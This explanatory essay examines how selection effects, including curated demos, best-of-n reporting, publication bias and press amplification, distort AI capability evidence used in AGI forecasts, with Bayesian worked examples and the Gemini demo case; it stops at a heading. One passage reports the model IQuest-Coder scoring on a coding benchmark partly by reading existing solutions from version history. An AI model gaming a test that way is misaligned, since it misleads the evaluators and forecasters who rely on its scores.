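# Selection effects in the evidence of AI capability used to update AGI forecasts

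## How evidence of AI progress reaches forecasters

An AGI forecast is an estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Forecast dates vary with the definition of AGI used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that match or outdo people at most economically valuable work across many fields. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a stricter definition, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

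Careful forecasters spread their probability over many dates instead of naming a single year. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) did this for a milestone short of AGI, the "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent probability of reaching the milestone by November 2027 and a 90 percent probability by April 2030. Eli Lifland, using the same model with different settings, gave a 50 percent probability by January 2030 and a 90 percent probability by October 2070.

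A forecaster's prior is the probability they hold before seeing a piece of evidence, and the update is the change in that probability after they see it. The size of the update should depend on how much more probable the evidence is if AGI is near than if it is far off, which in turn depends on how the evidence reached the forecaster. A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when the evidence someone sees is not a random or complete sample of the evidence that exists. A filter is any step that determines which results people produce, report or notice.

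### What forecasters cite

RAND's reviewers sort the main forecasting methods into expert surveys, prediction markets, models that project computing power, and extrapolations of measured trends. Trend extrapolation relies most openly on tests of what AI can do. Many of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and others use to compare models. The organisation METR instead uses its task suite to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 50% of the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a human professional. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, relied largely on this measure. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, so Greenblatt judged that progress was somewhat faster than before, but without the very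 large jumps that had seemed possible at the start of the year.

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons each time it changes its forecasts, so its 2026 updates are a good record of what counts as evidence. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. They cited faster growth in METR's time horizon and results from newly tested models. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought the milestone would require from three years to one because of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", an Anthropic model. They also mentioned Anthropic's revenue and gave a little weight to the views of researchers inside the AI companies.

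A larger update came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. They also extrapolated Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI had automated and how much faster its staff worked, but warned that such self-reports might be too optimistic.

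Others update their forecasts when AI reaches a landmark. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that sceptical colleagues twenty years ago would gladly have agreed to panic once AI solved the Clay Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. Now that AI has begun to solve them, Aaronson thinks people should honour that agreement instead of naming a new landmark each time.

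METR measures AI capability from outside the companies, but forecasters get the staff surveys, the automation figures and most of the solved problems from the developers themselves.

### From attempt to forecaster

Readers can trace most of how the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released by OpenAI in the summer of 2026, came to be published. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tries its models on open research problems while it is still building them. One unreleased model produced new results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The model then wrote out each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, so the proofs are correct. But readers cannot tell from the announcement how the ten problems relate to everything else the model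 attempted.

The first filter on results is the curated demonstration, in which a developer reviews its outcomes and decides which to show. OpenAI, for example, called the solutions it published "a selection". Unreported failures are a separate filter, because a developer can show only its best work and still report how many attempts it made, but the two usually occur together. OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in computing charges but did not say how many problems the same effort had failed to solve, as the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out. It did something close to this in October, when *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* included statistics on attempted problems with a much larger batch of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the figures as about 4,000 problems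 tried and 372 groups of results.

If forecasters hear that AI has solved some hard problems but not how many it tried, they have little idea how often it succeeds. The research group Epoch AI gives this as one reason for keeping a fixed list of unsolved problems. Its *About FrontierMath* says that the best AI results are impressive, but that it is difficult to tell how common they are among problems mathematicians care about. Selection is less of a concern when people singled out a problem before AI solved it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who grants that one could reasonably ask whether AI's earlier successes were on famous problems that happened to be easier for it. According to Yudkowsky, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the challenge that people had most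 often named in advance as a warning sign. It could not have been selected after the fact, although its proof still gives no success rate for other problems.

Much of the evidence of AI progress comes from the benchmark scores that developers publish with new models. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* points out that developers can choose among dozens of benchmarks and among methods of evaluation. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025 and found 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 63.2 percent were used by only one developer, and 38.5 percent appeared in only one release. These counts do not prove that anyone hid a bad score, because developers build models for different purposes and the study left out the longer technical documents, which may contain further results.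 But a forecaster who tries to compare two models, or one developer's models over time, will often find no common test.

Companies can also choose which model variants to report. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study that found large companies privately tested many variants on Chatbot Arena, a widely used chatbot ranking, and released only the best performers' scores. With this practice, known as best-of-n reporting, the published score is the highest of n attempts, so it tends to rise with n even if all the variants are equally good.

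Academic research is also subject to publication bias, the tendency for positive findings to be published more often than negative ones. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists the usual causes, among them rejection by journals, the time it takes to write up a failure and the lack of citations for doing so, and concludes that people who govern AI have a limited view of what it currently cannot do. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison from psychology that suggests how large the bias could be. Of 152 ordinary papers, 96 percent reported a positive result, compared with 44 percent of 71 papers that journals had promised to publish whatever the outcome. Some of that gap may come from researchers choosing guaranteed publication for their riskier ideas, so it is best read as a rough upper estimate of the bias in psychology.

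In at least one area of machine learning, abstracts rarely mention negative results. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined research that uses machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe fluid flow and much other physics. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. This specialty is narrow and differs from work on the large general models that move AGI forecasts, so the rate may not hold elsewhere.

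The press is the last filter. It mostly works with evidence that has passed through the others, and selects again for what is striking. Baack and colleagues cite an analysis by Nielsen, who found that media coverage of AI tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value; another study they cite, of newspapers in three countries, found a more mixed picture. Corrections to scores spread more slowly than the scores themselves. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how the model IQuest-Coder drew wide attention in the days after its release for a coding result. The model had achieved that result partly by exploiting a bug that let it read existing solutions in the version history instead of solving the problems.

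### Level, speed and representativeness

Forecasters use evidence of AI progress to estimate what AI can do at a given date, how fast its capabilities are improving, and how well the tested tasks represent cognitive work in general. The last matters because AGI means AI that can do most or all cognitive work. A selection effect can bias one of these estimates without biasing another.

Staff surveys can overstate how much AI speeds up work and still correctly measure how quickly that effect is growing. Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast and, seven months later, 4 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues, in their August update, track the excess over 1, which rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. They think the employees probably overestimate. If the employees doubled the true excess both times, the real values would be 0.125 and 1.5, which is still a twelvefold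 rise. The measured growth would be wrong only if the degree of exaggeration changed. If the employees were accurate the first time and doubled the true excess the second time, the real rise would be sixfold.

Errors in speed also cost a forecaster more. In the simplest version of the August model, Kokotajlo assumed a present speedup of 2, an excess that doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder at a speedup of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the present excess is really half as large, the date slips by one doubling, five months. If the doubling time is really ten months, the date slips by 21 months, to early 2030. (Kokotajlo had already trimmed both inputs relative to the surveys, which suggested a speedup of 4 and a doubling time of about three and a half months after a correction for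 one unusually strong model.)

Representativeness is harder to quantify. Baack and colleagues found that benchmarks of "general knowledge application", whose designers claim to measure knowledge or reasoning in general, mostly test science and engineering subjects, especially mathematics. Scores on these benchmarks can be accurate, and the improvement real, but still provide little evidence about the rest of what people do at work. This makes AGI dates hard to infer because, as Sarma and colleagues explain, a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contains.

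A biased choice of experts is a different problem from filtered evidence. AI Impacts argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people already optimistic about AI are more likely to make it their career. Surveys of AI researchers would therefore lean towards early dates even if every respondent had seen a complete record of AI progress.

### How far forecasters already know this

These weaknesses are known in the field. RAND's reviewers, who had language models draft most of their text and then checked and revised it, show that forecasters depend heavily on public evidence of capability but have little trust in benchmarks, the main source of that evidence. They note that prediction markets often shift quickly towards earlier dates after a major model release. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the community's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early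 2026. The reviewers also describe public benchmarks as failing measures of progress, because models reach near-perfect scores within months or a couple of years, test questions leak into training data, and it is often unclear what ability a high score reflects.

The reviewers also question whether the people who produce benchmark scores are independent. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. This became public only on the day the company announced its o3 model's score. The reviewers add that third-party evaluations often give substantially lower scores than developers report, and they want sustained testing based outside the frontier laboratories.

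Sarma and colleagues rate the general movement towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal, because surveys, markets and computing models all show it, and they rate specific dates as weak. They may be too confident in the first rating. The movement is broad, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates. But agreement between methods is strong confirmation only to the extent that the methods draw on separate evidence. Survey respondents and market traders read the same announcements, so if those announcements are selective, they would shift both groups' forecasts in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this problem elsewhere in their review, where they warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives and may therefore make correlated errors.

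People still disagree about the discount, meaning how much less forecasters should update because someone selected the evidence. One view is that the discount should be large, since a developer with many attempts and free choice of what to show could produce impressive announcements whether or not AGI were near. Another is that it should be small, since recent progress has exceeded most expectations. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. A third view is that forecasters should update more than the published evidence suggests, because developers keep their strongest models private and tests often fail to bring out everything a model can do.

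## How far to update on evidence that someone else selected

When a developer announces that its AI has solved a hard problem, a forecaster learns both that the AI solved it and that the developer chose to announce it. The size of the update depends on both. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains why with a coin that comes up heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both biases equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

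The same report of three heads can justify very different updates, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. If the speaker settled on those three flips before looking at any of them, the report is strong evidence. A head is twice as probable from a coin that favours heads as from one that favours tails, so three heads multiply the odds by eight, and the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 50 to 89 percent. If the speaker instead looked at all ten flips and picked out three heads, the probability rises only to 59 percent, because even a coin that favours tails gives at least three heads in ten flips about 70 percent of the time. And if the speaker mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability falls to 6 percent.

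So a forecaster should update on the fact that someone reported a result, taking into account how that person chooses what to report. The Monty Hall problem, which Yudkowsky also uses, works the same way. One of three doors hides a prize. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, switching to door 3 doubles the chance of winning. If the host opens door 2 whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching always loses.

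It is easy to discount selected evidence too heavily. Yudkowsky imagines a clever arguer, hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond, who must tell the truth but may leave things out. With enough true signs to choose from, the arguer could make a case for any box, but a good case is usually harder to make for a box without a diamond because there are usually fewer signs to cite. A convincing argument from a paid advocate is therefore weak evidence, and it is worth nothing only if the advocate could have argued equally well whatever was in the box. Yudkowsky warns in particular against dismissing any unwelcome argument just because somebody filtered it.

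### The best of n attempts

How weak the evidence is depends largely on how many attempts the speaker had to choose from. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether an AI system is strong or weak. On each attempt at some kind of problem, a strong system succeeds with probability p₁ and a weak one with a lower probability p₀. The developer makes n attempts and announces a success if there is at least one. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the developer has something to announce with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio is how probable the announcement is if the system is strong, divided by how probable it is if the system is weak:

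[1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ] / [1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ]

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) uses the same expression in a model of medical research, in which n teams test one idea and attention goes to whichever team finds something. In its example of a search for genes linked to schizophrenia, a study has a 60 percent chance of detecting a real link and a 5 percent chance of reporting a spurious one. The table uses those figures for p₁ and p₀ and sets the prior probability that the system is strong at 20 percent. The last column is the prior odds (20 to 80, or 0.25) multiplied by the ratio and converted back into a probability.

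| Attempts (n) | Chance of an announcement if strong | Chance of an announcement if weak | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 23% | 4.4 | 52% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 92% | 1.08 | 21% |

Extra attempts greatly raise the weak system's chance of at least one success but barely raise the strong system's, because the strong system would probably have succeeded early on. By fifty attempts, the weak system will also almost always have produced a success that the developer can announce.

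The forecaster would be much better off knowing how many attempts succeeded. If the developer reveals that exactly one of the five attempts succeeded, the ratio is 0.38 and the probability drops to 9 percent, because a strong system would seldom fail four times out of five. If three succeeded, the probability is about 99 percent. A forecaster who knows only that at least one of the five attempts succeeded would assign 52 percent in both cases.

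A large number of attempts does not always call for a large discount. Suppose a weak system has a one-in-a-million chance of solving each problem of a certain kind, and a strong system has a 1 percent chance. OpenAI's October release came from about 4,000 attempted problems. With that many attempts, the weak system would have a 0.4 percent chance of solving at least one, while the strong system would be practically certain to. A success on one problem chosen in advance would have given a likelihood ratio of 10,000 in favor of the strong system. Selection reduces the ratio to about 250, which still raises a prior of 20 percent to 98 percent.

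The discount nearly disappears when even the strong system rarely succeeds. If a strong system succeeds ten times in a million attempts and a weak one succeeds once, the likelihood ratio for seeing at least one success is 9.8 with 4,000 attempts, compared with 10 for a single attempt.

These figures assume that every problem in the batch is equally hard. When the chances of success differ, Ioannidis multiplies the separate probabilities of failure, so one easy problem can outweigh all the rest. Adding to the 4,000 a single problem that a weak system would solve half the time raises the system's chance of producing an announcement from 0.4 percent to just over 50 percent. The forecaster therefore needs to know how hard the solved problem was for a weak system, which is difficult to judge once somebody has solved it. This is a good reason to give more weight to problems that people named beforehand,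 such as the Riemann hypothesis.

### Whether AI can do something, and how often

One verified success can settle whether AI can do something at all, even if the developer left out many failures. For example, if a sceptic has said that no AI could prove a theorem that experts had failed to prove for a decade, a single checked proof refutes that claim, because unreported failures don't affect whether the proof is correct.

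An announced success does not show how often the AI succeeds or what a success costs on average. If each attempt costs $100, the average cost of a success is $167 when 60 percent of attempts work and $100,000 when one in a thousand works. A developer could announce the same success in either case and truthfully give $100 as the price of the run that worked. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for its summer solutions may also leave out the cost of failures on other problems.

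How much a low success rate matters depends on how easily someone can recognise a success. A computer can check a formal proof, so a developer can run a model thousands of times, discard the failures and still have something valuable. But if a person has to read every answer, a model that is right one time in a thousand is of little use. Much of the work covered by any definition of AGI has no easy and reliable check. A forecaster who takes a landmark proof as a sign that AI can do "most economically valuable work", in the definition RAND's reviewers use, is assuming a success rate that the proof does not establish.

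### The best of several scores

Selection inflates benchmark scores by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer tests k equally good versions of a model, whose scores differ only by chance and follow a normal distribution. On average, the highest score will be too high by 0.56 standard deviations if k is 2, 1.54 if k is 10, and 2.51 if k is 100. If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, the best of ten scores will be about 3 points too high.

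In practice some versions really are better than others, and developers test them all to find the best one to release. Suppose the real differences between versions have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the noise. The top score of ten will then be about 4.4 points above the average version's true level. Half of that is a real advantage, and the other 2.2 points are inflation from noise. A forecaster who subtracted the full 3 points would overcorrect.

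A reader who knows k can subtract the inflation, and may then be better informed than by one score drawn at random. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) shows that this depends on the distribution of the noise. With normal noise, the best of k scores is more accurate than a random score, provided the reader allows for the selection, because the highest score varies less from batch to batch than single scores do. For batches of ten, its standard deviation is 0.59 times that of a single score. With exponential noise, which occasionally produces very large values, the highest score varies more than a single score, and selection leaves the reader less well informed. The Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, lies between these cases. Selection then adds the logarithm of k to the score and changes nothing else, so a reader who subtracts that amount is as well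 informed as by a random score.

AI forecasters can seldom count on this benefit. All ten scores would be more informative than the best one, and developers rarely disclose k. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about k tends to hurt the reader, although a selected score can still be more informative than a random one. Their favourable result also requires a condition that fails when there are only two possible outcomes, so it does not cover announcements that a model solved a problem.

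### Unknown filters and repeated reports

Usually nobody outside the company knows n, so the forecaster has to spread probability over its possible values. Suppose, with the success rates in the table, that n is equally likely to be 1 or 50. The correct method is to average the chances of an announcement for each kind of system, then divide the strong system's average by the weak one's. A strong system produces an announcement 80 percent of the time (the average of 60 and 100) and a weak one 49 percent of the time (the average of 5 and 92). The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.6, which raises the prior of 20 percent to 29 percent. Averaging the two likelihood ratios, 12 and 1.08, would wrongly give 6.5.

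The result is so low because an announcement is a sign that the developer made many attempts. If the system is weak, a developer with fifty attempts is far more likely to have something to show than a developer with one. Forecasters who don't know n and simply average the updates they would make for one attempt and for fifty will therefore update too much.

Even a long list of successes from one developer can be poor evidence of a strong system if the same unknown selection process lies behind every report. Suppose the developer announces successes in three separate areas and made the same number of attempts in each, again either 1 or 50. A forecaster who treated the reports as independent would multiply three ratios of 1.6 and get more than 4. But a weak system with one attempt in each area would succeed in all three only about once in 8,000 tries, so if the system is weak, the developer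 almost certainly made 50 attempts in each. The correct ratio for the three reports together is 1.5, slightly less than for one report alone.

A new test by someone else is much stronger evidence than the developer's announcement. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) replied to Ioannidis in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* by showing that replication raises the probability that a finding is true. They also cite a genetics survey in which only 6 of the 166 associations that researchers had studied three or more times held up consistently. In the example with n = 50, the developer's announcement left the forecaster at 21 percent. If an outsider promises to publish the result either way and then gives the system one new problem of the same kind, a success raises the probability to 76 percent. The problem needs to be new because a success on the one the developer selected could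 just mean that the system solved the same easy item again.

A complete Bayesian treatment would require a probability for every rule the developer might use to decide what to publish, not just a list of values for n. These rules could depend on what the developer intends to announce next month or how it expects forecasters to react, and nobody can list them all. Forecasters can instead try a few plausible filters, including an unfavourable one, and check whether the conclusion holds. It holds in the example with a one-in-a-million chance under a filter of 4,000 attempts, but not in the example with a 5 percent chance under a filter of 50.

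### Levels and trends

Inflation in benchmark scores looks like progress only if it grows over time, as with the staff surveys at Anthropic. A developer that goes from testing 10 versions to testing 100 adds about one standard deviation to its best score, or 2 points in the example above, without improving anything. If the noise is normal, the effect weakens, and going from 100 versions to 1,000 adds only about 0.7 standard deviations. If the noise is Gumbel, it does not weaken, and a developer that doubled the number of versions every year would appear to improve by the same amount every year. So anyone who relies on a trend should ask whether developers have been selecting more heavily over time, as cheaper computing would let them do.

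A trend is also unreliable if the developer chooses which comparison to show. Suppose a new model gains 5 points on each of ten benchmarks, and the noise in each measured gain has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer publishes only the largest gain, readers will see an improvement of about 8 points. Selection here biases the slope itself, so the bias does not cancel. This is a real risk, because Baack and colleagues found that more than a third of benchmarks each appeared in only one model release. The risk is smaller when someone tracks results on the same test across every release and publishes the disappointing ones too.

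### Learning from silence

If an announcement is evidence that a system is strong, the lack of one must be evidence that it is weak. In the example with five attempts, a strong system leaves the developer with nothing to announce only 1 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a weak system. A forecaster who knows that the five attempts took place and hears no announcement should therefore cut the probability of a strong system from 20 percent to 0.3 percent. If there was only one attempt, the probability should fall to 10 percent. The more attempts there were, the less an announcement should raise the forecaster's probability and the more silence should lower it.

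These updates have to balance. Before the news arrives, the average of the probabilities that a forecaster might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the present probability. Otherwise the forecaster should have moved already. This gives forecasters a rough check on themselves. If their dates move earlier after nearly every big model release and hardly ever move back in the quiet months, they may be taking announcements at face value and ignoring the silences. (They may also have been surprised several times in the same direction, which can happen to a careful forecaster, so the check proves little over a short period.)

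Economists who study silence start from the unravelling result, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out in 1981. In a simple example, sellers' goods are evenly spread in quality from 0 to 100, and every seller can prove their quality at no cost. If all the sellers kept quiet, buyers would assume a quality of 50, so any seller above 50 would gain by speaking up. The silent sellers would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would speak up too. This continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain by speaking up, so buyers can safely take silence to mean the lowest quality.

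A developer may leave out a well-known benchmark because it never ran the test, so the omission is weaker evidence of a terrible score than this argument implies when applied strictly. Suppose each seller has proof of quality only half the time, and buyers know this. Silence should then lower a buyer's estimate from 50 to 41, and sellers whose goods are worse than that can hide among those who have no proof. If nine sellers in ten have proof, silence should lower the estimate to 24. A missing score should therefore lower an estimate more on a benchmark that every developer runs routinely than on an obscure one. The argument also assumes that the developer wants to look as good as possible, which may not hold for one that keeps its best results secret.

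Selection can even make a favourable result count against the person who presents it. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A contestant may show a judge one stick, and is paid if the judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches. A six-inch stick is longer than that, but if it is the longest of the five, the other four are shorter and the average is probably about four inches.

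Barnett and colleagues analysed answers from 723 people, 67 percent of whom expected contestants to show their strongest evidence first. When these participants saw weak evidence for one side, their belief in that side fell to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the other participants stayed at 50.

Similar reasoning applies to a benchmark score that barely beats the previous record. Suppose the old model's true level is 50, and the new model's score of 52 is the best from ten equally good versions whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best estimate of the new model's true level from that score alone is about 49, so it is probably no better than the old one.

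### How well readers correct for selection

Experiments on disclosure suggest that people correct for selection in the right direction but not far enough. In a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and those who withheld more tended to expect receivers not to be sceptical enough.

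*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) examines why readers make this mistake. Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them more numbers, favouring those that agreed with their guess, and participants knew this. In one task, people who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so their expected value was 70 each and the right estimate was 110. Participants in a control group, who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, gave a median answer of 110. Those who had to account for the hidden numbers themselves gave a median of 120.

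Individual participants varied widely around that median. Enke estimated how far each person had neglected the hidden numbers, and the answers of 60 percent best fitted either a full correction or none at all. Many participants apparently never thought of the hidden numbers. An on-screen reminder about them cut the neglect by about half, while more complicated arithmetic increased it. Telling people the true answer after each round did not help, which is discouraging for forecasters, who get their feedback years late if they get it at all. But forecasters can easily copy the reminder by making a habit of writing down, before they update on an announcement, which results the developer probably had but did not mention.

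*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest laboratory parallel to AI announcements, because its experiment varied the number of results a sender could choose from. The sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and drew N balls from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. The letter A was on 45 percent of the balls in the red urn and 10 percent in the yellow. In the simplest version, the sender could show the receiver one ball, and earned more the more strongly the receiver believed the urn was red. The best-of-n formula applies directly, with p₁ = 0.45 and p₀ = 0.10. If the sender has only one ball and shows an A, the receiver should believe "red" with probability 0.82. If the sender has 50 balls and shows the best one, an A is almost certain from either urn, so the receiver should stay at about 0.50.

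Receivers who saw an A gave an average answer of 0.82 with one ball and 0.64 with fifty. They had clearly noticed the selection but had not discounted enough for it. Some senders passed up the chance to mislead, so 0.50 is not quite the right standard. In one version with fifty balls, 17 percent of senders consistently avoided showing high letters when the urn was yellow, although this cost them money. Farina and colleagues therefore also calculated the best response to what senders actually did, and found that receivers made about two thirds of the correction needed.

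A forecaster who assumes that every developer always shows its most flattering result will discount too much if some don't. Companies may behave differently from the senders in the experiment, who were students playing for about $30. A company has far more at stake and also a reputation to protect.

The experiment is also relevant to proposals to make developers publish results. Senders could show one ball out of ten or fifty, and they nearly always did, so requiring them to show one would have changed almost nothing. Similarly, requiring every developer to publish a benchmark score will do little if the developer can choose the benchmark.

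### From a likelihood ratio to a date

The last step is to turn the ratio into a date, which can be shown with invented probabilities. In a "near" world, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 years, and in a "far" world, at any time in the next 50. A forecaster gives the near world a probability of 20 percent and the far world 80 percent. The chance of AGI within 10 years is then 36 percent, with 20 points from the near world and 16 (a fifth of 80) from the far one. The median date is just under 19 years away.

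Suppose first that today's AI is always strong in the near world and always weak in the far world, so the ratios in the table above apply directly. A success in a single attempt raises the probability of the near world to 75 percent and brings the median forward to about 6 years away. If the success was the best of five attempts, the median is about 8 years away, so the forecaster keeps most of the shift even though the ratio has fallen by nearly two thirds. If it was the best of fifty, the median hardly moves.

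This version overstates the evidence from the announcement, because AI could be very good at the tested task even if AGI is still far off. Suppose instead that the system is strong with probability 80 percent in the near world and 40 percent in the far one. Even a forecaster who knew for certain that the system was strong would then have a likelihood ratio of only 2 in favour of the near world, and a median forecast of 12.5 years. An announcement must shift the forecast less than that, because it leaves some doubt about whether the system is strong.

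| Evidence | Median if the tested skill separates the two worlds perfectly | Median if it separates them loosely |
|---|---|---|
| No announcement expected or received | 18.8 years | 18.8 years |
| Success in a single attempt | 6.3 years | 13.7 years |
| Best of 5 attempts | 8.1 years | 15.2 years |
| Best of 50 attempts | 18.2 years | 18.5 years |

When few attempts lie behind an announced success, selection reduces the shift in the forecast less than a weak link between the tested skill and AGI does. With one attempt, weakening that link cuts the shift from 12.5 years to about 5. Raising the number of attempts from one to five then cuts it by only another year and a half. With fifty attempts, selection removes nearly all of the shift, however closely the skill is tied to AGI.

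## The view that announced successes deserve a large discount

Forecasters who favour a large discount think that most announced AI successes are closer to the best of fifty attempts than to a single try. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who uses AI in his own research, writes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that most of the evidence on whether AI can do research mathematics did not come from controlled experiments, and that much of the public evidence has a severe reporting bias: "successes are announced and failures are not".

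Tao lists facts that announcements often omit: how many attempts there were, how much people helped, how much computing power the work took, and how much of the answer was already in the literature. The last of these can change what a success shows. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* recalls that OpenAI researchers once said a GPT model had "found" the solution to one of the hundreds of open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found a published solution by searching the literature. That is good evidence that AI can search the literature, but not that it can prove new theorems. Tao also warns that a problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty, because nobody has seriously tried many of the easier Erdős problems.

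In a January post on Mastodon, Tao (2026) wrote that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and make no progress have little incentive to say so, and that their reports are less likely to go viral if they do. So forecasters who follow AI through social media would see a disproportionate share of successes even if everyone published their failures.

Tao draws no conclusion from this about when AGI will arrive. In his essay, he sets aside the question of how capable AI is, assumes for the sake of argument that it will soon manage a reasonable share of research mathematics, and asks what mathematicians should value in that case. He does not dismiss the successes either. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, he describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", but also says that 2025 was the year AI started being useful for many different tasks.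 He objects that announcements do not reveal a success rate, and points to controlled testing by outsiders as the remedy.

### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023, Google promoted its new model Gemini with a video in which the model appeared to talk with a person while watching their hands. It commented on a drawing as a squiggle became a duck, followed a ball hidden under moving cups, and recognised a game of rock, paper, scissors. TechCrunch reported that the video had a million views in about a day.

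Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, recounts Bloomberg's report that Google had used still frames from the footage and typed its prompts, so Gemini had not been watching or listening. Google had described much of this itself in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a guide by a Google creative director on a page for developers. The guide shows that for rock, paper, scissors, the model received pictures of all three gestures together, with a typed hint that this was a game. For the cups, the prompt set out a written format for recording the ball's position and gave two worked examples before asking about a new swap. Chen adds that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right", and that swapping two empty cups sometimes seemed to cause errors.

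Google's vice president Sissie Hsiao defended the video as "completely real", saying that all the prompts and responses were genuine and that Google had only shortened parts of it. DailyAI's *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* (2023) points out that the video's first few seconds included a partial disclaimer, text that mentioned showing the model "a series of images". DailyAI's own writers had missed it in their excitement. If Hsiao was right, the video was fair evidence that Gemini could give each of those answers at least once, but poor evidence that it could do so from live video, without hints, or reliably.

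Within a week, a developer had rebuilt parts of the demonstration to run live, using GPT-4 Vision, an OpenAI model released about a month before Google's video. Android Authority's *YouTuber uses GPT-4 Vision to do Google's Gemini demo actually in real-time* (2023) found the result less polished than Google's. A Tom's Guide reporter installed the code, and it worked (*YouTuber recreates 'faked' Google Gemini video*).

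Google took longer to build what its own video showed. Four months after the video, Gizmodo's *Google’s Gemini Demo* described those capabilities as "still nowhere close to reality". Gemini now accepts audio and video and can hold a conversation in real time, according to AI Engineer's summary of a 2026 talk by Patrick Löber of Google DeepMind.

### Cognition's Devin

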